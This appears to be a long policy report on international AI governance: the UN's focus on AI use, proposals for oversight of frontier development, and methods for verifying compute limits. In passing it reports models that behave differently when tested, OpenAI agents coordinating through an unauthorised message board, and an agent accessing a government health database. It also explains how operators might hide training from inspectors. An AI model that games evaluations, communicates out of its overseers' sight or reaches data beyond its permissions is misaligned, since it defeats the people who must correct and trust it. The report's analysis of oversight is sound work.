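Of ITU's member states, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed its Final Acts. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability over the next four years, and to build technical expertise in developing countries. ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, so the public can't yet see what happened to the American prohibition. The announced priorities don't reveal the outcome, because ITU could write standards for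 security and interoperability with or without a ban on governance work.

### What would make a benchmark a supply-side rule

Developers can use F.748.44 while training a model, so the benchmark could serve as a supply-side tool. But it doesn't require anyone to test a model at any stage, so it isn't a supply-side rule. The table compares it with a standard that could govern releases.

| Question | F.748.44 | A standard that governs release |
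|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody | The developer and an independent tester |
| At what stage? | Any | Before release or large-scale internal use |
| What do they test? | Performance, reliability and robustness | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards as well |
| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing automatic | More safeguards, a delay or no release |
| What gives it force? | Companies' and buyers' choice | A law, with a regulator that can check |

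ITU's engineers could help with the tests, because small differences in method can change the results substantially. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network on any one attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt per network will report a success rate of about 10%. A laboratory that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A rule that restricted models scoring above 20% would apply to this model under the second laboratory's method but not the first's. An agreed standard could fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the time it gets. Testers would still have to deal with models that detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

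A government or regulator, not ITU, has to choose the threshold for such a rule, secure access to the unreleased model and decide what happens if the model fails the test. The European Commission already has the power to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict them in the EU, so it could give an agreed test legal force there without waiting for a treaty. It might get a suitable test sooner from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science than from ITU, because the network's members already run joint testing exercises and a single government could block approval at ITU.

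## Why international bodies have concentrated on use

The General Assembly, UNESCO and ITU have all adopted some text that bears on how companies develop AI, but most of their work concerns how people use it. Critics, diplomats and UN officials have offered several explanations for this focus. Almost any of them could plausibly explain why the UN publishes toolkits for ministries, so it helps to compare what they predict about timing, who supports which text, and what should happen when circumstances change.

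### Founding mandates

If the agencies concentrate on use because of their founding mandates, we would expect each one to work mainly on AI in its own field and to keep roughly the same emphasis for as long as its mandate stays the same.

UN agencies mostly keep to their fields: UNESCO to education and culture, ITU to networks and standards, and the WHO to health. In its 2024 white paper, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recommended building on the instruments that UN bodies already have, partly because states take so long to create new treaties and institutions. Many of these instruments can be applied to AI in schools and hospitals, but none was designed for frontier training runs.

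The Board also looked for lessons in civil aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, where UN bodies have experience of auditing and monitoring, but warned that AI is more decentralised. That is true of AI's use in thousands of clinics and banks, but it poorly describes frontier development, which a few companies carry out in a few countries. The agencies also had a stake in the Board's conclusion, because a new AI body would compete with them for money.

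The agencies' emphasis has changed, though their mandates haven't. In *Global governance and the normalization of artificial intelligence as ‘good’*, Strange and Tucker (2024) traced how the UN human rights office (OHCHR), the WHO and UNESCO have discussed AI. All three used to criticise unequal power in the AI economy, but later presented themselves mainly as helping others to apply the technology. Strange and Tucker link this change to crises, above all the pandemic, when AI began to look like a remedy for overstretched healthcare. They treat "artificial intelligence" as an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a phrase so open that different groups can attach their own hopes to it.

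The study uses discourse analysis, which can show that the three bodies' language changed and how the bodies justified the change, but not what they would have done without the pandemic. The study also centres on health, so its findings may not apply to ITU or the General Assembly. But it does suggest that an agency with a fixed mandate can either criticise AI companies or promote their products.

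Mandates explain even less of the General Assembly's focus on use, because the Assembly can discuss almost anything within the scope of the UN Charter. Its members wrote the Global Dialogue's mandate themselves in 2025, and none of the mandate's seven themes names the development of frontier models. The mandate is so recent that it mostly reflects what governments wanted.

### What governments asked for

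If governments' preferences explain the emphasis on use, governments should care more about capacity-building than other groups do, and UN texts should reflect governments' priorities. The consultations before the Geneva Dialogue provide the most direct evidence. The UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue says it had received 1,532 written submissions by the end of April 2026. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

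According to the UN's launch announcement, carried by IT-Online, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, and more than 500 submissions included requests for the process to continue after July.

The method limits what these rankings show. The form, which the OECD (2026) also completed, listed the seven themes and let respondents choose up to four. The rankings probably reflect how many respondents chose each theme, not how strongly they felt about it. If 90 out of 100 governments had chosen capacity-building and 85 had chosen safety, capacity-building would have ranked first even though nearly all of them wanted urgent action on safety. The announcement gives no percentages, so the actual gap could be this small or much larger.

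The wording may also have led governments to favour capacity-building, because the form was about priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A health ministry can train nurses but can't inspect a laboratory in California, so it might choose capacity-building even if it worries more about the laboratory. The safety option, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", was also broad enough to cover both a hospital chatbot that gives bad advice and a frontier model that can break into banks, so a group that put safety first wasn't necessarily asking for supply-side rules.

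Even with these problems, the rankings fit the UN's output well. If each of the 193 member states had sent one submission, they would have supplied about 13% of all submissions, but they have all the votes in the Assembly. The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue reflected the governments' ranking of priorities more than the other groups' rankings.

Many governments want both the capacity to develop AI and safeguards on it. In September 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the UN General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models. He also said that countries "must build the capacity to audit these models", according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Some civil society groups also want both. Organisations in the global South asked for "red lines" that AI must not cross, along with finance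 and capacity-building, in a submission (GSA, 2026).

### Whether exclusion or dependence is the greater harm

Many developing countries consider exclusion from AI a harm in itself. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, described their fear of being left out again: "We missed the first industrial revolution, the second one, the third one." *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026) reports that he also worried about poorer countries becoming testing grounds for other people's systems. Egriselda López, the Dialogue's co-chair from El Salvador, told eTrade for all that many countries "still don't know how to make good use of AI".

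A government that holds this view has good reason to put use first. Patients in a district without a doctor already go undiagnosed, and an AI assistant might help them this year. A frontier model that escapes its developer's control could do far more damage, but the government can't do much to prevent it.

Bradley McNeil, a doctoral candidate at McMaster University, thinks the emphasis on use makes countries more dependent. He studied how the UN has discussed AI governance since 2019 and, in a summary for Tech Policy Press, reports that it has consistently treated adoption as a prerequisite for development and digital inclusion. He also finds that it has favoured private investment, cross-border data flows and the spread of AI in the global South. He argues that the UN has focused on how more countries can join the AI economy and has hardly considered whether they should.

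A government that wants more AI needs data centres, and it invites private investors to build them. Even if a domestic company owns the buildings, it will probably fill them with NVIDIA chips, connect them to Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud and run OpenAI's models. The country then has more AI, but it depends on these suppliers and has little more control over the technology. McNeil expects the proposed Global Fund for AI to have the same effect if technology companies contribute computing power, models and training. The UN's Scientific Panel has warned about the concentrated power of these same companies.

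In a related criticism, Aneja and Gupta, of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, call the Dialogue "techno-developmentalist" because it assumed that more access to AI is desirable and treated a lack of access as a deficit. They point out that this leaves little room to ask whether AI works well in development projects, or who profits from them.

These critics are right that having access to AI is different from controlling it. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, when an American order took it offline. But dependence can still be better than exclusion. A clinic that loses its AI assistant for 19 days still has its help for the rest of the year, and can work from its paper guidelines during the outage if it kept them. The critics' argument is stronger where a government has removed the alternative to AI, for instance by dismissing staff. The UN could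 also reduce dependence without discouraging adoption by paying for open-weight models and local testers.

### Reliance on companies

McNeil's account suggests another explanation, that UN bodies avoid supply-side rules because they need the companies' money, equipment and expertise. If so, they would criticise concentration in general terms but leave the companies' control of development alone, which is the pattern McNeil finds. He notes that the UN's advisory experts warned about concentrated AI capabilities in 2023, but these concerns were largely missing from the Global Digital Compact a year later.

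Companies have been involved in the process. McNeil's *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*, a presentation mainly about the OECD, quotes a description of UNESCO's Business Council according to which the private sector "played an instrumental role in the construction" of the Recommendation on AI ethics. Gill told Cheney that one of his goals for 2026 was to learn from companies how they govern AI day to day. Executives from several large AI companies are members of ITU's Global Commission.

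None of this proves that companies kept supply-side rules out. The Compact differed from the experts' report partly because governments had to negotiate it, and they could have removed the passages on concentration for their own reasons. McNeil's study is an analysis of language, so it can't separate the companies' influence from that of governments that want investment. Companies helped to shape UNESCO's Recommendation, but it still includes a provision that developers should test risky systems before sale. Companies also didn't finance everything. The four organisations that the UN lists as supporting participants from developing countries at the Dialogue were the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry.

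### The American refusal

No international body can examine an American AI laboratory if the United States forbids it. If American refusal explains why the UN has concentrated on how AI is used, UN texts should have covered how AI is developed more while the United States was cooperating, and less after it stopped.

The United States was fairly cooperative until 2025. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, it endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, backed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and led the General Assembly's first AI resolution in 2024. In August 2025 it let the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue pass by consensus.

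A month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day. CSIS says the administration objects because it thinks international rules would slow innovation, promote values it doesn't share and give the Chinese Communist Party more influence. It would rather spread American chips, cloud services and models until they become the standard in practice. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation".

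In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's 40 members. The Panel can't make recommendations or inspect laboratories, so the American objection extended beyond supply-side oversight. On 25 June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg offered other countries an alternative he called "innovation sovereignty", in which they would contribute to new technology through partnerships among market economies instead of trying to build every part of it at home (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). According to Tanner and colleagues, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI opportunity at the same summit.

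The United States did send an official to the Dialogue in July, the White House adviser Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. She was promoting the use of AI, which is further evidence that some governments prefer the UN to concentrate on use.

The United States remained opposed to international control of AI in the autumn. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, also describes a narrow deal between the United States and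 China on AI incidents. The administration was apparently willing to cooperate on a supply-side subject with the one country that has comparable developers, as long as the UN didn't run the arrangement.

This refusal by the United States cannot be the main reason the UN has emphasized use. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation and the General Assembly's first two AI resolutions, passed in 2024, already dealt mostly with use, and all three were adopted before the United States turned against UN involvement.

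The explanation is more convincing in a broader form, which is that the United States kept the examination of frontier models in its own hands even when it was cooperative. In 2024, while American diplomats were leading a resolution mostly about use, the US government was signing its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. This explains why the UN has no access to laboratories, which is Accascina's second complaint. It is a much weaker explanation for why UN texts pay so little attention to development, because the Assembly could have recommended outside testing even without permission to carry it out.

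### China's support for a UN role

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, which seems at first to count against any explanation based on host states. In September 2025 China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for norms and standards based on international consensus and criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", an obvious reference to American export controls. CSIS thinks China sees the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence among developing countries.

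The kind of governance matters, though. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, collected 794 documents containing Chinese diplomats' speeches at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They marked each passage by theme and counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as another theme:

| Theme paired with AI | Share of the 412 pairings |
|---|---|
| Development | 40% |
| Governance | 29% |
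| Security | 13% |
| Society | 9% |
| Economy | 7% |
| Hegemony and the West | 2% |

Chinese diplomats therefore talked about governance a good deal, but most often linked AI with development. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło find that the speeches left out enforcement, surveillance and data governance, and relied on broad principles that let each country keep its own policies. The counts can't show what a passage argued, and diplomats' speeches are an imperfect guide to what a government would accept in negotiations. Still, a UN that followed these speeches would focus on capacity-building and do very little inspection.

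China's position also changed little in the autumn of 2026. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported in late September that China did not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. In October, China released its "Xiong'an Vision", which favours UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). China risks little by accepting oversight in principle while the United States is certain to refuse it. Nobody will know how China would respond to a serious request to inspect one of its laboratories until someone makes one.

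### The search for consensus

UN officials have been frank about how hard it is to get agreement. At ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give the global South real power over AI's rules. She replied that the UN is "the sum of 193 member states" and that finding agreement among them is "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reports. On another panel, ITU's deputy secretary-general, Tomas Lamanauskas, said that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. He expected the world to rely on "national frameworks applied globally" and on company policies that cover users wherever they live.

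The search for consensus may explain the emphasis on use, since it would lead negotiators to keep what nobody opposes and drop the rest. Help for poorer countries usually survives this process, but a duty on developers would meet objections from the countries that host them. CSIS considers the resolution that created the Dialogue a lowest common denominator. The UN also made the Dialogue "not a negotiating forum" so that every country could take part without having to agree on a text.

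Lamanauskas's point concerns binding rules, however. Most UN texts on AI are voluntary, whether they deal with use or development, so the difficulty of agreeing a treaty can't explain why the voluntary ones mostly concern use. States can also adopt voluntary supply-side texts, as the G7 did with its code of conduct for developers.

A vote in November 2026 is a better test of whether the need for consensus was the main obstacle to supply-side rules. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, gave up on consensus and approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Only 43% of the countries that took part supported it. If consensus had been the main obstacle, a majority free to ignore objections might have added supply-side rules, but the draft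 concerned the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and development. Russia introduced the draft, which the Russian legal news agency RAPSI describes as supporting the Panel and the Dialogue.

The vote suggests, though only weakly, that removing the need for consensus would not by itself move the UN towards the supply side. Most of the governments that want the UN to have a larger role also want it to concentrate on development. But a development committee was unlikely to write rules for laboratories, and some governments may have opposed the draft because it came from Russia. Both the United States and the EU objected to it, although the EU supports the Dialogue and has the strictest supply-side rules.

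### Staff and money

A body with few specialists should choose meetings and guidance over technical inspections. In its white paper, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recommended that UN bodies "invest in and develop in-house granular and comprehensive AI expertise", which implies that they didn't have enough in 2024. The Dialogue has no large staff of its own. ITU, UNESCO, the UN's technology office and the Secretary-General's office share its secretariat, and travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions.

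Uncertain mandates make recruitment harder. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that the Panel had a three-year remit and that the Dialogue was authorised to meet only once more, although the UN describes it as annual. A skilled evaluator with an offer from an AI company would have little reason to take a UN job that might soon end.

But the shortage of money doesn't explain why the UN would spend what it has on use, because capacity-building costs more than evaluation. A UN evaluation unit that employed 100 people at $500,000 each, including their computing, would cost $50 million a year. The $3 billion that Guterres wants for the Global Fund could pay for it for 60 years. Governments have given the UN too little money for either capacity-building or evaluation, and those that have asked for more have mostly asked for help with skills and infrastructure.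 The unit would also need access to models, which requires the consent of the developer or its host state, whatever the unit's budget.

### The exclusion of military AI

The Panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI, and states discuss military AI elsewhere. In November 2025, for example, the Assembly's First Committee, which covers disarmament, adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain proposed by South Korea and the Netherlands (Lee, *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*). CSIS thinks states prefer to discuss military AI in specialised security forums.

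This division could push the UN away from frontier models because tests for the most worrying capabilities are militarily sensitive. An evaluator who measures how well a model breaks into computer networks may learn what the host country's intelligence services can do with it. The US government already treats its own review of frontier models as a security matter, so American officials could easily argue that a civilian UN body should not do this work.

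The military exclusion doesn't fully explain the emphasis on use. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems for military purposes, but it still requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models. Companies train these models mainly for ordinary customers, so a civilian body has good grounds to ask how they were tested.

Security forums have also begun to discuss frontier models. On 23 September 2026, France chaired what the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. France argued that AI spreads knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring AI within the Council's remit. The meeting gave the subject more prominence but did little to bring inspections closer, because the United States and China can each veto them.

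### What fits the Secretary-General's change of emphasis

Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems on 6 July 2026. On 22 September he asked the General Assembly for a risk management framework with independent oversight, and two months later he presented it at Bridgetown. The explanations for the concentration on use lead to quite different expectations about such a change.

| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect in 2026 | Fit with Guterres's change |
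|---|---|---|
| Founding mandates | The same emphasis as before | Poor |
| Governments' preferences | A change once many governments ask for one | Partial |
| Reliance on companies | A change once companies accept or want one | Partial, and only from September |
| Host-state refusal | More caution as the American position hardened | Poor |
| Consensus | Bolder speeches than negotiated texts | Good |
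| Staff and money | No new technical ambitions | Poor |
| Exclusion of military AI | Little attention to models with military uses | Poor |

The need for consensus is the explanation that fits best. Guterres and the Dialogue's co-chairs spoke at the same meeting in July, and only Guterres, who doesn't need anyone's agreement to make a speech, asked for frontier baselines. The explanations that fit poorly may still account for the lack of results, since his speeches did not give the UN more testers or make the United States more willing to open its laboratories.

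Governments' preferences changed too, but mostly after Guterres's July speech. Support for the call led by Norway and Finland, for example, grew during the autumn. Company leaders began to ask for international safeguards in September. These changes could have encouraged Guterres to go further in the autumn, but they don't explain why he started.

The Panel's preliminary report, published five days before the July speech, is a more likely influence. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Events then made the case more urgent. In September, a Panel brief on the July hack of Hugging Face described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed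 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Strange and Tucker found that the pandemic helped turn UN bodies towards promoting AI. The incidents of 2026 seem to have pushed Guterres in the opposite direction. The effect of a crisis seems to depend on whether people see AI as its remedy or its cause.

Guterres's own convictions probably mattered as well. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, note that he has repeatedly warned that AI must remain under human control, and they consider the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. Not needing American support for another term can't explain why he waited until 2026, because he has been in his second and final term since 2022. If his successor drops the subject in the first year while serious incidents continue, that will suggest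 that Guterres's personal views mattered more than the incidents.

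## Proposals for international oversight of development

Guterres has asked for independent oversight of advanced models without saying who would carry it out. Researchers and former officials have proposed more specific designs, ranging from a small UN team that tests models by invitation to a treaty that bans training above a fixed size. The table orders them by how demanding they are.

| Proposal | What developers would accept | What host states would accept |
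|---|---|---|
| UN evaluation unit | Tests they have agreed to | UN testers with access to unreleased models |
| Shared tests and incident reports | Common tests and disclosure of serious failures | Sharing findings with other governments |
| Certification of national regimes | National rules that meet an international minimum | Outside review of their regulators, and trade limits if they fail |
| Inspection agency | Inspectors in offices and data centres | Foreign inspectors on their territory |
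| Chip non-proliferation | Oversight as a condition of buying chips | Tracking of every advanced chip |
| Limits on training | A ceiling on the size of training runs | The same ceiling for their own projects |

### A small UN evaluation unit

In his PassBlue essay, Accascina suggests that the UN start with a small permanent evaluation unit instead of a new agency. UN80, the organisation's current reform programme, would provide the mandate. The UN would build the unit from existing resources such as its International Computing Centre, and invite AI companies to extend their voluntary testing agreements with the British and American institutes to include it. Governments that can't test a frontier model themselves would then get some assurance about it before release.

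Accascina expects companies to join out of self-interest. They already cite British and American tests as evidence of responsible behaviour, and a UN test would give them similar evidence for customers in other countries. It might also spare them separate demands from dozens of governments.

The UN testing unit would be cheap and quick to set up, but a company could skip it, as Anthropic skipped AISI with Mythos 5.1. A computing centre can supply servers, but the UN would still have to recruit people who know how to test models for hacking or bioweapons skills. The host state could also shut the unit out. The American order of June 2026 cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, so it would have excluded most of a UN team. Accascina doesn't say what the unit would do about a model that failed its tests.

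Britain could provide part of the same benefit sooner by sharing AISI's findings with other governments, without giving another group of testers access to the model. But those governments would have to trust Britain, and Accascina wants an arrangement in which they wouldn't have to.

### Shared tests and incident reports

National institutes could also pool their work without a UN unit. Belfield imagines them telling each other when a company plans a training run, exchanging collections of dangerous answers, and dividing up the research so that one institute specialises in biology and another in reading models' internal states. If the institutes agreed on the same steps to test for a danger, and their governments wrote those steps into law, this would create an international standard without a treaty.

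Institutes would join to save effort, and companies would join to avoid repeating similar tests in each country. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with such institutes also develop the technical skills to verify agreements. It wants the United States to prepare verification measures with China through the two countries' existing dialogue on AI.

The proposals in *International AI Institutions* include a global incident database with a standard reporting format, and a network that could issue "red notice" alerts about dangerous systems. Developers could contest an alert before an arbitration board. A bank in Nairobi could use such an alert to block an AI agent that had attacked a bank in Lisbon. Companies would probably report more if the full details stayed confidential, but the public would learn less.

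Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory tests of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

### Certifying national regimes

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states create an International AI Organization to check countries rather than companies. It would certify countries whose laws and regulators met agreed minimum standards for civilian AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling advanced chips to those countries. The proposal is modeled on the UN's aviation and shipping agencies and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

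Frontier states might accept this approach more readily than inspection because their own regulators would deal with the companies and foreign officials would see fewer secrets. Countries without an AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Every state would have a reason to join, since those that stayed out would lose access to markets.

Trade sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate.

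This would put a lot of pressure on a small exporter, but much less on the United States. Companies now use AI to write software, design products and answer customers, so a strict ban would cover a large share of what American companies sell, and few countries could afford to enforce it. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model was used to design a car. The plan would be easier to apply to AI services and chips than to goods in general. It needs at least one of the two main host states as a founding member.

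### An inspection agency

Belfield's International AI Agency would examine companies and data centres directly. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would promote a technology and guard against its misuse by setting standards, monitoring compliance and sharing access to AI for public purposes. Belfield expects it to grow in phases. First, national institutes would evaluate models and build a network, and governments would agree on standards at summits. The agency would then compare companies' published promises with independent findings, and only later send auditors into data centres. Several institutes already test models and run joint exercises, so governments have made some progress on the early phases.

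AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a faster and more intrusive method called "Whole-Lab Inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs.

There are precedents for inspection by rivals and by international staff. AMC Insights (2026) describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, checking the trucks that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons instead employs about 100 international civil servants as inspectors. Rivals have a strong motive to find cheating, but if only the United States and China could inspect, a country such as Kenya would have to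 trust their findings. International staff would therefore serve the other 191 UN members better.

### Non-proliferation of chips

Belfield proposes supporting the inspection agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified rules on frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. The agreement resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

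Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that full control of new chips would require inspectors to follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. They think this is technically feasible today because few companies can make these chips and a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

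The agreement would work best on countries that import chips and have no alternative. It would do little to constrain the United States, whose companies design the chips. China would probably see it as an extension of American export controls. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a largely Chinese group that favours a UN-centred system, criticises such controls as part of a zero-sum approach. Advanced chips also run finished models, so a government's refusal to sign could harm its country's hospitals.

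### Agreed limits on training

The most demanding proposals would cap AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop companies from building AI much smarter than humans until researchers know how to make it safe, which they say could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction from AI a serious possibility.

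Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 used about 20 times the upper limit in 2023, and DeepSeek-R1 used about four times. Companies could still use existing models. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At the useful speed assumed earlier for smuggled chips (4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip), 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

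Better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute, so the treaty would also restrict some research. The United States and China would run it through an executive council that could later admit other countries. The two would join if each feared the race more than it wanted to win it. Other countries would face a mix of benefits and sanctions.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets or help authoritarian governments. They also say that the political will doesn't exist. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects that China is behind on models and hardware and would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. Verification could address the concern about cheating, but whoever is behind would still have an advantage,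 because they could catch up to a fixed limit while following the rules.

Governments would also want to know how such a treaty would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) found no specific conditions for ending the whole treaty in any of the nuclear weapons, biological weapons and environmental agreements it examined. It recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when larger training runs could safely resume. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. One drawback of a known end date is that companies could spend the initial period preparing for a burst of training.

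### Support inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, a letter to the US government. They asked the government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI development. They argued that companies might soon automate AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

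At launch, 1,134 AI staff had signed a letter asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026). The letter's website later listed 1,171 signatories, and the Institute for Progress counts more than 1,300. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter's message.

ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) covers a letter whose signatories wanted the option of slowing down, which is less than the headline suggests. They addressed Washington, not the UN, and didn't endorse a particular treaty or inspector. Still, the letter is good evidence that support had spread well beyond outside campaigners. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reports that some company leaders went further in September, when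 Amodei called on AI companies to slow their releases and others backed the idea.

Companies could act on this without waiting for a treaty, for example by letting outsiders test verification equipment in one of their data centres. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

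### What a developer would declare

Inspection and limits depend on states being able to check on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides this task in two: inspectors confirm that a state's declared computing follows the rules, then look for computing it hasn't declared.

A developer would first declare its data centres, its chips and how the chips have been used. For a training run, it would also record the code, the data and a series of saved copies of the model. Inspectors could pick a saved copy at random, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next copy. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, inspectors who repeated 50 of them would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of finding at least one false stretch. In a run of 10,000 stretches, repeating 50 would take only 0.5% of the original compute.

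The check is harder in practice because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time, and a cheat could design data to produce a convincing false record. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem. Once inspectors know they have the right model, they can run the agreed safety tests on it.

### What chips and data centres reveal

Inspectors also have to check that a known data centre isn't doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources of evidence: security features that log what the chips run, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Staff can provide more evidence through interviews and whistleblower programmes, and intelligence agencies can look for violations independently.

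Some simple verification measures could start soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years. Cameras inside would show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips.

Power readings are less conclusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power, network traffic and chip activity, but notes that power alone can't distinguish training from work such as climate simulation. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 computing jobs were secret training runs, and the software was equally accurate on training runs and other jobs, it would flag about 9 or 10 of the training runs and about 50 of the other jobs.

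An operator might also cheat by mixing a little training into the ordinary work of serving customers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a dataset of the electric current drawn by NVIDIA H200 chips running such a mix. Small measurement errors could hide this training. A data centre with 10,000 chips can do about 10^25 operations in a month. If inspectors could measure that total only to within 10%, the operator could hide 10^24 operations, enough for the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow anyone.

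### What stays hidden

Inspectors can't put sensors in a data centre they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the buildings housing only 15% of them. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a full search would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that it would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

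Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100 chips) and missed all four below that. The next table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would need to break three proposed limits from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of draft agreements, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

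| Hidden H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | Almost none; they fit in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 10 months | 80 years | Cooling units like those on a supermarket |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years | Large cooling plant |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Very large site, difficult to conceal |

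The strictest limit is the hardest to enforce. A developer could secretly exceed 10^24 FLOP in less than a year with a container of chips, but would need a huge hidden site to exceed 10^27. However, the looser limit would allow 50 times as much compute as was used to train GPT-4, and better algorithms would make models trained within that limit more capable every year. Concealment also makes enforcement harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

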